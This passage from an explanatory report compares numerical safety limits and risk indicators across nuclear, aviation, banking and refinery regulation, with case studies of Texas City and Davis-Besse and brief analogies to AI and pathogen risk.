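The objectives also leave out some of the worst effects of an accident. They cover deaths but not land left uninhabitable, which NRC staff described in 1997 as a major consequence of the Chernobyl accident. Staff raised the gap again in 2000 and, after the Fukushima accident, in 2012. Each time the Commission declined to add a goal, and in 2013 it settled for better guidance on counting economic losses in cost-benefit studies. In 1985, the NRC's advisory committee of outside experts pointed out that the cancer objective limits the risk to an individual, regardless of how many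 people the plant endangers, so a reactor near 500 people would get the same result as an identical one near 500,000.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC history, published in August 2025, records no change to the policy since 1986, but the rules around it are being revised. According to the Federal Register (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations and guidance. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

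Plant owners may already make some changes without asking the NRC first, provided that the change does not increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. One part of the proposal would let them use the frequencies in the working limits (core damage and large early release) to help show this, together with arguments about safety margins and layers of protection. The agency presents the calculation as a supplement to its traditional rules. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

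The proposal would put more weight on figures that the owner produces, although better calculations can help inspectors spend their limited time on dangerous changes rather than trivial ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same owner and basic design. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. If an owner can change the result that much by recalculating, someone else should probably check it too.

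### The British scheme

British regulators treat risk above one level as unacceptable and risk below a second, lower level as broadly acceptable, and they do not usually press for further reductions below the lower level. Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For nuclear plants, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) puts the levels at a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million risk of death to a member of the public per plant-year.

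In British law, a safety measure is "reasonably practicable", and the operator has to adopt it, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is more demanding than an ordinary cost-benefit test, in which a measure fails if its cost exceeds its benefit.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. Over 40 years the expected number of deaths is 0.4, and a new filter would halve it. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested spending up to $5 million for each early death averted, which would make the filter worth $1 million. If the filter costs $1.5 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A British operator would probably have to install it anyway, though not if it cost $50 million.

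The United States nearly adopted a similar scheme. The same committee proposed pairs of numbers, with an upper level that no plant should exceed and a lower one to aim for. It also proposed a duty to reduce risk further where the cost was reasonable. In its 1982 draft, the Commission still said that the risk to society should be "as low as reasonably achievable". It dropped the phrase from its 1983 trial policy, which confined cost-benefit tests mainly to plants that missed an objective. The final policy left out the cost-benefit figure.

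The phrase remained in the separate rules for routine radiation exposure, where it is known as ALARA, but in July 2026 the NRC proposed removing it there too. In an interview for Federal News Network's *NRC seeks 'clarity' in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Nieh compared ALARA to adding a second rule on a road with a speed limit of 55, to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which drivers, police officers and courts would all interpret differently. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied in The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) that workers and the public would receive higher doses to save the industry money.

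Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the NRC still accepts the model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, and that it rejected the idea of a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. This is awkward for the proposal, because if the model is right, some exposures that comply with the limits will cause cancers that a cheap precaution would have prevented. Nieh reasonably objects that an open-ended duty is hard to enforce consistently, but the British scheme addresses much of this problem by setting a broadly acceptable level of risk, below which the pressure to reduce it further should ease. That level need only be low enough that the money would do more good elsewhere, even if some risk remains. The NRC would replace ALARA with a graded approach that specifies when a dose calls for additional controls, which could serve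 a similar purpose if the agency sets those doses low enough.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between frequent accidents that kill few people and rare ones that kill many. If 10,000 people each have a 1 in a million chance a year of dying because of a nearby plant, the plant might kill one of them every century on average, or all 10,000 at once every million years. In both cases, the individual risk would be exactly at the British threshold for broadly acceptable risk.

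To distinguish them, an analyst can estimate F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, for each number N, and plot F against N on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the plant's curve must stay below it. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a similar method for reactors that used the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths.

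Under the British criterion, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is likely to happen more often than a stated frequency, however small the risk to each person. This fixes one point on the chart of frequency against deaths. Judging accidents that could kill 500 or 5,000 people requires a line through that point, and the slope of the line determines how much more weight one large disaster gets than several smaller ones that kill the same number of people in total.

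The formula for a straight line on such a chart is

F = C ÷ Nᵃ

where C sets the height of the line and *a* its steepness. If *a* is 1, the chart has a slope of −1, and an accident ten times as deadly may happen a tenth as often. F times N stays constant, so every death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with thousands of others. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, chose this slope in 1981 for a limit on property damage, as the NRC history recounts, because it treats equal expected losses equally. If *a* is 2, an accident ten times as deadly may happen only a hundredth as often. The regulator is then willing to accept some additional deaths in small accidents to avoid a large one.

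In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee took a position in between. To give companies a reason to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents, it proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as the exponent *a*, this would allow an accident ten times as deadly about a sixteenth as often. The final policy did not include the coefficient.

There are good arguments for a steep line. A disaster that kills 5,000 people in one place can overwhelm local hospitals and destroy the community that would otherwise recover. It can also end public support for the technology, a concern the Commission raised about core damage in 1986. The argument against a steep line is that a death in a small accident matters as much as a death in a large one, and a regulator who spends heavily on preventing rare disasters may save fewer people overall. The Bureau of Reclamation accepts this argument,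 so its line for dams has a slope of −1 up to 1,000 deaths and is flat beyond that.

For accidents near the original point, the choice of exponent matters only moderately. At 500 deaths, exponents of 1 and 1.2 give limits that differ by a factor of 1.6. But a pandemic could kill 50 million people, a million times the death toll in the British criterion. The permitted frequency would then differ by a factor of 16 between exponents of 1 and 1.2, and by a factor of a million between 1 and 2. If a regulator extended the line that far, the limit would depend largely on an exponent that nobody chose with pandemics in mind.

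### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Unit of exposure | Who is protected | Who sets the number | How compliance is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems, US and Europe | flight hour, for each failure condition | people on board, and ground crew where relevant | aviation regulators | the manufacturer's safety analysis, with no single catastrophic failure |
| US nuclear safety goals | reactor-year | the average person within one mile (prompt death) or ten miles (cancer) | the NRC's commissioners, after public comment | mainly through ordinary regulations; risk studies for core damage and large early release |
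| British nuclear levels | plant-year | a member of the public | the nuclear regulator | a risk estimate, and an argument that further reductions are not reasonably practicable |
| British criterion for 50 or more deaths | year | everyone a single accident could kill, counted together | the safety regulator | an estimate of how often accidents of that size would occur |

The numbers are hard to compare directly because the aviation limit is per flight hour and the nuclear limits are per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the American limit on large early releases, 1 in 100,000 per year, is about one in a billion per hour, the same as the aviation figure. But the aviation figure applies separately to each of a hundred failure conditions. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year could therefore have a catastrophic system failure about every 3,300 years and still be within the combined limit.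 That is three times as often as the NRC's figure for core damage and 30 times as often as its figure for a large early release. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a large release can affect far more people than a crash.

### What the numbers depend on

All of these schemes depend on a design that stays much the same for years. The aviation figure is an average over the whole life of every aircraft of a type, and a manufacturer who changes a certified design has to assess the effect on the original safety analysis. When a system is so new that there is little data, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or design. The manufacturer can relax this as experience accumulates, for example by lengthening the time between checks. In nuclear power, according to POWER, the NRC finds that its framework for water-cooled reactors has limited applicability to designs that use other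 coolants, even though the basic physics is decades old.

Learning from failures in service works well when early failures are small enough to survive. AI models change too fast to build up much of a record, and a laboratory could not responsibly collect one by letting an altered virus escape. In both cases, it is unclear how low a probability of catastrophe the evidence could ever support.

The schemes also need a regulator that can refuse approval. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, and the NRC can demand more than its own regulations require if it discovers an unforeseen hazard. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. An official who can reject the analysis is the obvious check on this. AI companies, by contrast, decided for themselves in 2024 whether to train or release a model.

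Finally, setting a numerical limit requires a list of the ways a system can fail. Aircraft engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. Their calculation still omits sabotage, and it omits pilots' and mechanics' mistakes because the FAA does not think anyone can usefully quantify them. Complex software can be in more states than anyone could test, so the agency relies on strict procedures for writing and checking it. The NRC also left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

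For AI and pathogen research, deliberate misuse is one of the main routes to catastrophe, so a calculation that excluded it would miss much of the risk. Including it would be difficult, however. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations working with AI do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Regulators can set other requirements when they cannot list every relevant scenario. The FAA exempts much of the evacuation equipment on airliners, which includes slides, exits and emergency lights, from its probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. So many different things can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define scenarios in which to calculate the odds of a failure.

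## Choosing what to measure

An organisation cannot directly measure a probability of one in a billion, so to find out whether a risk is rising, it has to track something it can observe, such as the number of leaks at a refinery or the share of aircraft that come in to land too fast. A badly chosen indicator can be worse than none, because managers who see a reassuring figure may not act to make a dangerous plant safer.

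### Working backwards from a loss

Beasley and colleagues recommend starting with the loss, then asking what would happen shortly before it and what would cause that. Their example is a company that might break a debt covenant, a condition in its loan agreement. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a manufacturer pays $2 million a year in interest and has promised its lenders to earn at least three times that amount. It earns $8 million, so it can lose up to $2 million of its earnings without breaking the promise.

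Shortly before a breach, the company's sales would probably fall, its cash would run short and it would take on more short-term debt. These changes are easy to track, but by the time they show up, the company may have only weeks to negotiate with its lenders. The causes come earlier: a slump in its customers' industry, higher material prices, a labour dispute or the loss of key staff. Tracking customers' financial reports and the price of steel might give the company several months' warning.

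Earlier signals are usually less certain. Suppose a slump among customers leads to a breach one time in ten, while falling sales combined with a shrinking cash balance do so one time in two. The company should then respond to the slump with an easy step, such as calling its lenders, and save painful cuts for the later signal. Beasley and colleagues don't expect one indicator to capture a whole risk, so they suggest monitoring several together and giving more weight to those that have predicted past losses well.

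*Risk Reporting & Key Risk Indicators*, by Boyd, Moolman and Nwosu, describes how an American utility with about 10,000 employees used this method. Groups of six to eight experts met in workshops to draw a "bowtie", a diagram with the causes of an event on the left and its consequences on the right. They traced one event, a damaging order from the company's regulator, to causes that included rising energy prices, higher customer bills and a weak economy. The manager responsible for the risk then chose a measure for each cause and collected three years of past data on it.

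### Tests of a good indicator

An indicator should be tied to a cause of the loss, but companies often choose what is convenient to measure. *The Art & Science of Key Risk Indicators* (Chou, Fulbright and colleagues) compares five companies, two of which had turned their existing performance measures into risk indicators. Their indicators were mostly lagging, because performance measures record what has already happened.

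Everyone who collects the figure also has to measure it the same way each time. If several divisions count the customers in financial trouble, they need to agree on how late a payment must be and on which division counts a customer they share. The utility's indicator for energy prices is ambiguous because Boyd and colleagues describe it both as a ratio and as a percentage change from the previous month, with anything above 1 marked red. If it is the ratio of this month's price to last month's, any increase is red, but if it is a percentage change, an increase of half a percent is green.

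A signal is early enough if it leaves time for the planned response. For example, two days' warning of a flood is enough if the plan is to open a spillway gate, but not if the gate still has to be built.

Each indicator needs an owner who can act on it. The utility named an owner for each of its 14 main risks, and one of its indicators was the state's unemployment rate, which no utility controls. CFA Institute's *Navigating the Future of Risk Functions* (2025) recommends that investment firms try to remove such outside factors, for example by comparing their portfolio's volatility with the whole stock market's. This makes it easier to hold a manager responsible, but the comparison will not change if the whole market becomes more dangerous. The utility's approach seems better for catastrophic risk, since a dam operator who controls the gates needs to know about the rain even though they cannot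 control it.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to improve without reducing the risk. This becomes difficult once people's pay or reputation depends on it.

### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. When the liquid was 158 feet deep, the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

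Before the accident, the refinery's rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average, according to *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009). But most workplace injuries come from causes such as falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with the chemicals in the pipes. Preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases is known as *process safety*, and a refinery can be good at preventing falls while its process safety gets worse.

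The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that the Texas City refinery's yearly count of leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004. In more than three quarters of one tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range that the level gauge could measure. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

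BP's executives considered intervening further at the refinery but held back because injury rates had improved. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high, which left less attention for rare disasters. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as CBS News reported.

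### The dispute over leading and lagging

The Baker panel also blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators instead of leading ones. Hopkins thinks this confuses whether an indicator is leading or lagging with which hazard it measures. An injury rate is a lagging indicator, but it failed at Texas City because it measured the wrong hazard. The panel itself recommended that BP count fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, all of which it classed as lagging.

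He found a similar problem in an influential guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Suppose a refinery tests its alarms every month. The share of tests that staff complete on time is a leading indicator, and the number of alarms that fail in a real emergency is a lagging one. The guide is inconsistent about the number of alarms that fail a test. Its formal definition makes this a leading indicator, because a routine check revealed the faults, but one of its examples of a lagging indicator includes such failures.

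Hopkins thinks it matters more whether events are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. Deaths may be common enough across a whole industry to show whether safety is improving, but a single plant can go years without one, so it has to count something more frequent, such as leaks. If leaks occur independently, chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 400 up or down by about 20, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase of 208 at Texas City.

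Hopkins advises measuring the countable events closest to the harm, while Beasley and colleagues want signals as close as possible to the root cause. Their advice differs because it serves different purposes. Hopkins wants to judge whether safeguards work, and failures in actual use are the best evidence of that. A company that wants time to respond to a new danger needs the earlier signal, even if it is less reliable.

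Hopkins's paper drew replies from more than a dozen academics and practitioners. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, divides them into those who defended the distinction but disagreed about its meaning, and those who wanted to discuss something more useful, such as whether indicators help an organisation learn. Some of the defenders define a leading indicator as one that can predict whether an organisation will become more or less vulnerable. That definition keeps the valuable part of the idea, because managers need advance warning.

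Mazri goes further than Hopkins and argues that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is badly defined. Economists first used the terms for signals that come before or after a turning point in the economy. In safety, the turning point might be a leak, the failure of a safeguard or a change in the organisation, so the same indicator can be leading for one manager and lagging for another. For example, a failed alarm test comes after the maintenance error and before the explosion. The terms are still usable if whoever applies them specifies which harm the signal should precede and by how long.

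### Accidents and precursors in aviation

The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, separates lagging indicators of rare, severe outcomes from those of frequent, minor outcomes, which it also calls precursors. It pairs both with indicators that measure safety work.

| Danger | Safety work | Precursor | Severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds near an airport | bird scaring, grass mowing | birds detected on radar | damage to an aircraft or engine from a bird strike |
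| Aircraft leaving the runway | share of pilots trained in stabilised approaches | unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings | runway excursions per 1,000 landings |

An approach is unstabilised if, for instance, the aircraft is still too fast or too high shortly before landing. Most such landings end safely, so there are far more of them to count than accidents. Suppose an airport averages one runway excursion every 20 years and 200 unstabilised approaches a year. If both rates double, the chance of a year without an excursion falls only from 95 to 90 percent, so a year without one is very little evidence that the risk hasn't risen. Unstabilised approaches rise to about 400 a year, which anyone keeping count would notice within months. ICAO warns that relying on accident counts can produce false confidence in a system that is close to an accident.

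The calculation assumes that the two rates rise together. If the excursions come from ice on the runway, approaches could stay stable while the danger grows. Safety specialists have often overlooked this. A popular pyramid diagram, based on research into workplace injuries, puts a few serious accidents on top of many minor ones, and people have taken it to mean that reducing the minor ones will prevent the serious ones. But a minor injury such as a sprained ankle is not a step towards a process accident such as an overflowing tower, and Mazri writes that nobody has shown the pyramid's relationship to hold in process safety.

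The oil industry adopted a layered system of its own after Texas City. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* recounts that the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard in 2010 with four tiers of process safety indicators. The top two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the lower two are for use within a plant. Mazri regards this standard as derived from the pyramid. The tiers can still help a refinery find failing safeguards, but a low count in the bottom tiers doesn't prove that a large explosion is unlikely.

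Precursor counts also depend on the amount of activity and on people's willingness to report. If pilots stray from their assigned altitude three times in July and six times in August, but traffic has doubled, the rate is unchanged. ICAO says that staff may report less after a change in working practices until they accept it, and may report more when the legal protection for reports changes. An increase in reported near misses can therefore be a good sign, if it means that staff are reporting more of them. At Texas City, eight earlier incidents had involved the vent system that later released the liquid. Three of them were missing from every BP database, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

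### How rewards spoil an indicator

For most of the Texas City workforce, 50 percent of the bonus depended on cutting costs and 10 percent on safety, which BP measured by recordable injuries. Even this small weight seems to have had an effect, because reported injuries fell to very low levels. Hopkins suggests that praise and pride can matter as much as the money. Three workers died in 2004, but the injury rate did not include deaths, and BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce that year because the rate had improved.

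People who are rewarded for an indicator have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the risk. Hopkins considers measures of safety work especially vulnerable to this. A manager who has to train 200 people can shorten the course, and one who has to complete 50 repairs recommended by an audit can do them less thoroughly. Both can do this in good conscience, whereas understating the number of equipment failures requires some dishonesty.

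That last point holds best for failures that a machine records. When a count depends on workers' reports, workers can make it look better by not reporting failures. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences." The computer records of the tower's level didn't depend on workers' reports, but they were useful only if somebody looked at them.

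Removing the reward can also do harm. Texas City tracked the percentage of process safety tasks that staff completed on time. It fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager in charge said it had been falling since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The percentages alone are not enough to tell whether staff did less safety work once the bonus no longer depended on it, or whether some of the earlier 95 percent was hasty work that staff then stopped doing.

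The CFA Institute's article suggests linking indicators to rewards to win managers' support, and the Baker panel wanted a significant part of refinery managers' pay to depend on process safety. Hopkins supports the panel's proposal but would investigate a poor figure before penalising anyone, since the cause may be a lack of staff or money. He would also give senior managers personal goals within their control, such as making a personnel manager responsible for filling safety-critical jobs.

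Pairing measures makes cheating harder. If a refinery tracks the share of alarm tests completed on time and the share of alarms that fail them, rushed tests may produce an implausibly low failure rate. The refinery could also record how many alarms fail in use soon after passing a test, a count that a hurried inspector cannot easily lower.

Audits help if the auditors don't depend on the unit they check, but the findings must also go to someone who can order repairs. Beasley and colleagues describe the people who manage a risk as the least objective source of data about it. At the utility, the risk director and a committee challenge the figures every quarter. At Texas City, a 2003 audit criticised the refinery for letting safety tasks become overdue, and managers responded mainly with a campaign to make workers follow rules.

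An organisation can also rotate the measures that affect pay, so staff have less time to learn how to game any one of them. The fall in completed safety tasks after 2003 shows the danger of doing this carelessly. One precaution is to keep collecting and reviewing the old measure after its bonus ends, which also preserves the long data series needed to spot trends. Beasley and colleagues recommend replacing indicators when an organisation's strategy or surroundings change, because even a good indicator can lose its value.

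### When the path to disaster is a guess

Working backwards from a loss to its causes is much harder when nobody has seen the loss. Beasley and colleagues note that companies usually lack internal data on risks they have not met before, and suggest using outside sources, such as registries of other organisations' losses. No registry covers engineered pandemics or AI catastrophes, so the causes on the left side of a bowtie diagram for either are guesses, and there is no evidence to show which indicators deserve more weight.

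An indicator can be precise but irrelevant to the risk. Suppose an AI company tests how well its models answer questions about dangerous viruses, because it assumes that a lack of knowledge stops most would-be attackers. If the main obstacle is instead practical laboratory skill, the score could rise from 60 to 90 percent with little change in the risk. A later model that guides a novice through the practical work could be much more dangerous and still score 90 percent. Measuring the score more precisely would not reveal either problem.

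A laboratory could make the same mistake by counting torn gloves when the most likely route for an escape was a live sample that staff thought they had killed. Texas City shows that experienced managers can monitor the wrong path to an accident even in an old industry where explosions are well understood. With a new technology, it makes sense to write down the assumed path beside each indicator and to choose indicators for several competing paths. Tests of individual safeguards are still useful because a laboratory does not have to wait for an outbreak to check whether its method of killing samples works.

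Some warnings will fit none of the chosen indicators. Before an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, the plant had an unusual incident involving very low temperatures, which nobody treated as a warning. Hopkins observes that such events can be too rare and poorly defined to serve as indicators, but that companies should still look for them and respond.

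## Setting alert levels

Once an organisation has chosen an indicator, it has to decide which value should make someone act. An alert level that is too low produces *false alarms*, which waste effort and lead people to ignore later alarms, while one that is too high produces *missed alarms*, in which the danger grows and nobody responds. Indicators rise and fall by chance even when the risk stays the same, so no alert level avoids both errors completely.

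Airlines often set alert levels by comparing an indicator with its past values. Bank supervisors base theirs on how often a sound forecast would fail by chance, and the American nuclear regulator bases its levels on how much a reading raises the estimated risk of an accident.

### Levels based on past performance

ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets out a method that uses the indicator's values from the previous period. The organisation works out their average, μ, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary:

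SD = √(Σ(x − μ)² ÷ N)

where x is each value and N is the number of values. The alert levels for the next period are the average plus one, two and three standard deviations.

Suppose an airline records these monthly rates of unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings:

9, 12, 10, 7, 11, 13, 10, 8, 13, 11, 7, 9

The average is 10. The squared differences from it add up to 48. Dividing by 12 gives a variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2. Next year's alert levels are 12, 14 and 16, which are one, two and three standard deviations above the average.

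A single month above the lowest level means very little. If the values follow a bell curve and nothing about the airline changes, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one month in the year will exceed 12, but less than a 2 percent chance that one will exceed 16. A common rule is therefore to raise the alarm after one month above the top level, two in a row above the middle level or three in a row above the lowest. Together, these conditions produce a false alarm in about 5 percent of years.

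An alert triggered by several high months in a row helps to catch moderate increases that last. If the airline's true average rose from 10 to 13, it would wait 15 months on average for a single month above 16, but less than seven months for three in a row above 12.

The method has a serious flaw. Suppose the next year starts normally and then goes badly wrong:

9, 11, 8, 12, 10, 7, 17, 17, 20, 21, 23, 25

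The alarm goes off in July, as it should. But when the airline recalculates its alert levels in January, the bad months raise both the average and the standard deviation.

| Year the levels come from | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Bad year | 15 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 33 |

If the rate now settles at 20, twice the rate in the normal year, it will not reach even the lowest alert level. ICAO acknowledges that a more volatile history usually gives a "more generous" alert level. The airline could avoid the problem by keeping the old levels until it finds out what went wrong. It could also set a target that doesn't depend on last year, as in ICAO's example of halving the rate of runway excursions in four years.

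The flaw is worse for a technology that changes quickly. Suppose an AI developer's last four models scored 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent on a test of dangerous knowledge. That steady rise ought to worry the developer, but it also pushes the top alert level for the next model up to 98.5 percent, so a score of 90 would not reach it.

ICAO says alert levels of this kind suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, which produce plenty of data. It considers them less reliable where people are a large part of the system, and does not require them for every indicator.

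### Levels based on the chance of error

Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to cover trading losses. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*, and supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to count exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's investments all day. The higher count applies. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot lower its count by losing records.

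A sound model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives an 8.1 percent chance of no exceptions, and the chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2 percent. A supervisor who flags every bank with five or more exceptions will therefore flag a sound model 10.8 percent of the time.

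A poor model can also produce few exceptions by chance. If losses exceed the forecast on three days in 100 instead of one, the bank should average 7.5 exceptions a year but still has a 12.8 percent chance of four or fewer. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for other cutoffs.

| Exceptions needed to flag a model | Sound model flagged | Model with twice as many exceptions passes | Model with three times as many passes |
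|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

The best cutoff depends on how common poor models are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a supervisor tests 100 banks, ten of which have models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. With a cutoff of five exceptions, the supervisor flags about nine of the poor models and ten of the sound ones, so more than half of the alarms are false. If missing a poor model does as much harm as flagging a sound one, the best cutoff is seven. If it does ten times as much harm, the best cutoff is five, and if it does 100 times as much, the best is three. With a cutoff of three, the supervisor would flag about 41 of the 90 sound models every year.

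For any catastrophic risk, the alert level should be low because missed alarms are so harmful. But most alarms will then be false, and people will stop taking them seriously unless the first response takes little time or money.

The Committee uses three zones because no single cutoff kept both kinds of error low. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is amber (often called yellow), and ten or more is red. In the amber zone, the bank can present more information about its model, and the supervisor raises its capital requirement in steps. The multiplier on the model's estimate is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine, and 2 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

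The steps are roughly in proportion to the likely error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98 percent of days instead of 99. If losses follow a bell curve, correcting this means making the forecast about 13 percent larger, which matches the step from 1.5 to 1.7. A sound bank that has an unlucky year has to hold somewhat more capital for a while, which is much easier to justify than banning its model.

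The calculation assumes that bad days are independent. In a market crisis they tend to cluster, so one turbulent month can push a bank into the amber zone after years of green results. The test also counts exceptions regardless of size, so a loss slightly above the forecast has the same effect as one ten times larger.

### Levels based on added risk

Since 2000, the NRC has assigned one of four colours to each indicator that reactor owners report every quarter. Its *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) links the colours to increases in core damage frequency. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns, or *scrams*, per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running time.

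| Colour | Typical increase in core damage frequency | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | close to normal | 3 or fewer | the owner corrects any problems |
| White | up to 1 in 100,000 per year | more than 3 | the NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | up to 1 in 10,000 per year | more than 6 | the NRC must take specific action |
| Red | more than 1 in 10,000 per year | more than 25 | the loss of safety margin is unacceptable |

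A reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5, which is white.

To set the yellow and red levels for scrams, analysts took risk models of a sample of plants and raised the scram rate until the core damage frequency had increased by the chosen amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose a normal plant has one scram a year, and one scram in 500,000 ends in core damage. Six scrams a year would add five times 1 in 500,000, or 1 in 100,000, to the annual core damage frequency, which is where yellow starts. The actual risk from a scram varies considerably between plants, so the same scram rate can add more risk at one site than at another.

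The NRC set the boundary between green and white at a value that about 95 percent of plants had stayed within in the past. It decided against using the average plus two standard deviations because poor performers could loosen that threshold. If 19 plants have two scrams each and one has 12, the average plus two standard deviations is 6.9. If the worst plant has 22 instead, it rises to 11.7. A threshold that 95 percent of the plants meet stays at two in both cases. The NRC also based its thresholds on data from the 1990s and did not recalculate them every year, so a bad year cannot loosen them as it did for the imaginary airline.

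The white threshold of four or more scrams in a year produces few false alarms, but it often misses a real increase in a plant's scram rate. A plant that averages one scram a year has about a 2 percent chance of reaching the threshold in a given year. If its average doubles to two, the chance is still only about 14 percent.

Counting scrams could also discourage operators from shutting down a reactor by hand when they should. Some industry representatives raised this concern, and the NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months. It kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams.

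Several indicators have no link to a risk model. For emergency drills, NRC staff found that plants had succeeded in 96 percent of 1,410 opportunities to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective action. To set a standard, they treated the square root of the percentage, 9.7, as a standard deviation, subtracted it from the percentage, and rounded the resulting 87 percent up to 90. The NRC concedes that this may not be rigorous. The calculation has no statistical meaning, since taking the square root of 0.96 instead of 96 would give a standard deviation of 98 percentage points. The 90 percent standard is a judgement that a group of experts agreed to, and it may still be sensible.

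### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

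Davis-Besse's indicators had stayed green. When the NRC first tested its indicators on 17 plants, it had used Davis-Besse as an example of average performance. The indicators could separate poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at distinguishing between those in the middle.

One indicator measures leaks of cooling water and turns white at 50 percent of the amount that the plant's operating rules allow. But the NRC counts only leakage from known sources, and nobody had identified the leak in the head. Including unidentified leakage would probably not have helped, because the leak was well below the limit of one gallon a minute. The threshold came from an operating rule, and no one had calculated how much a small leak in that place would add to the risk of an accident.

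There were other warnings. Staff kept having to replace air filters in the containment building because rust and boric acid clogged them. Inspectors had found cracked nozzles at similar plants in 2001. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection, but the agency then agreed to let it run until February 2002.

Afterwards, the NRC set up a task force to study its own mistakes. In February 2003, the NRC ordered the owners of plants of this type to inspect their reactor heads regularly. It also strengthened its own inspections for boric acid corrosion. But it made no significant changes to the leakage indicator, according to its technical basis. This was reasonable, since someone who looks at the metal can find corrosion that would not show up in the leak rate, but it makes safety depend on inspectors having enough time to look.

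### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC has since reduced that time. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the agency's top staff official, King (2026), proposed cutting routine inspections from 2,018 to 1,245 hours per site per year. The cuts would include some of the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. The commissioners voted on March 25, 2026, to adopt the new approach, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

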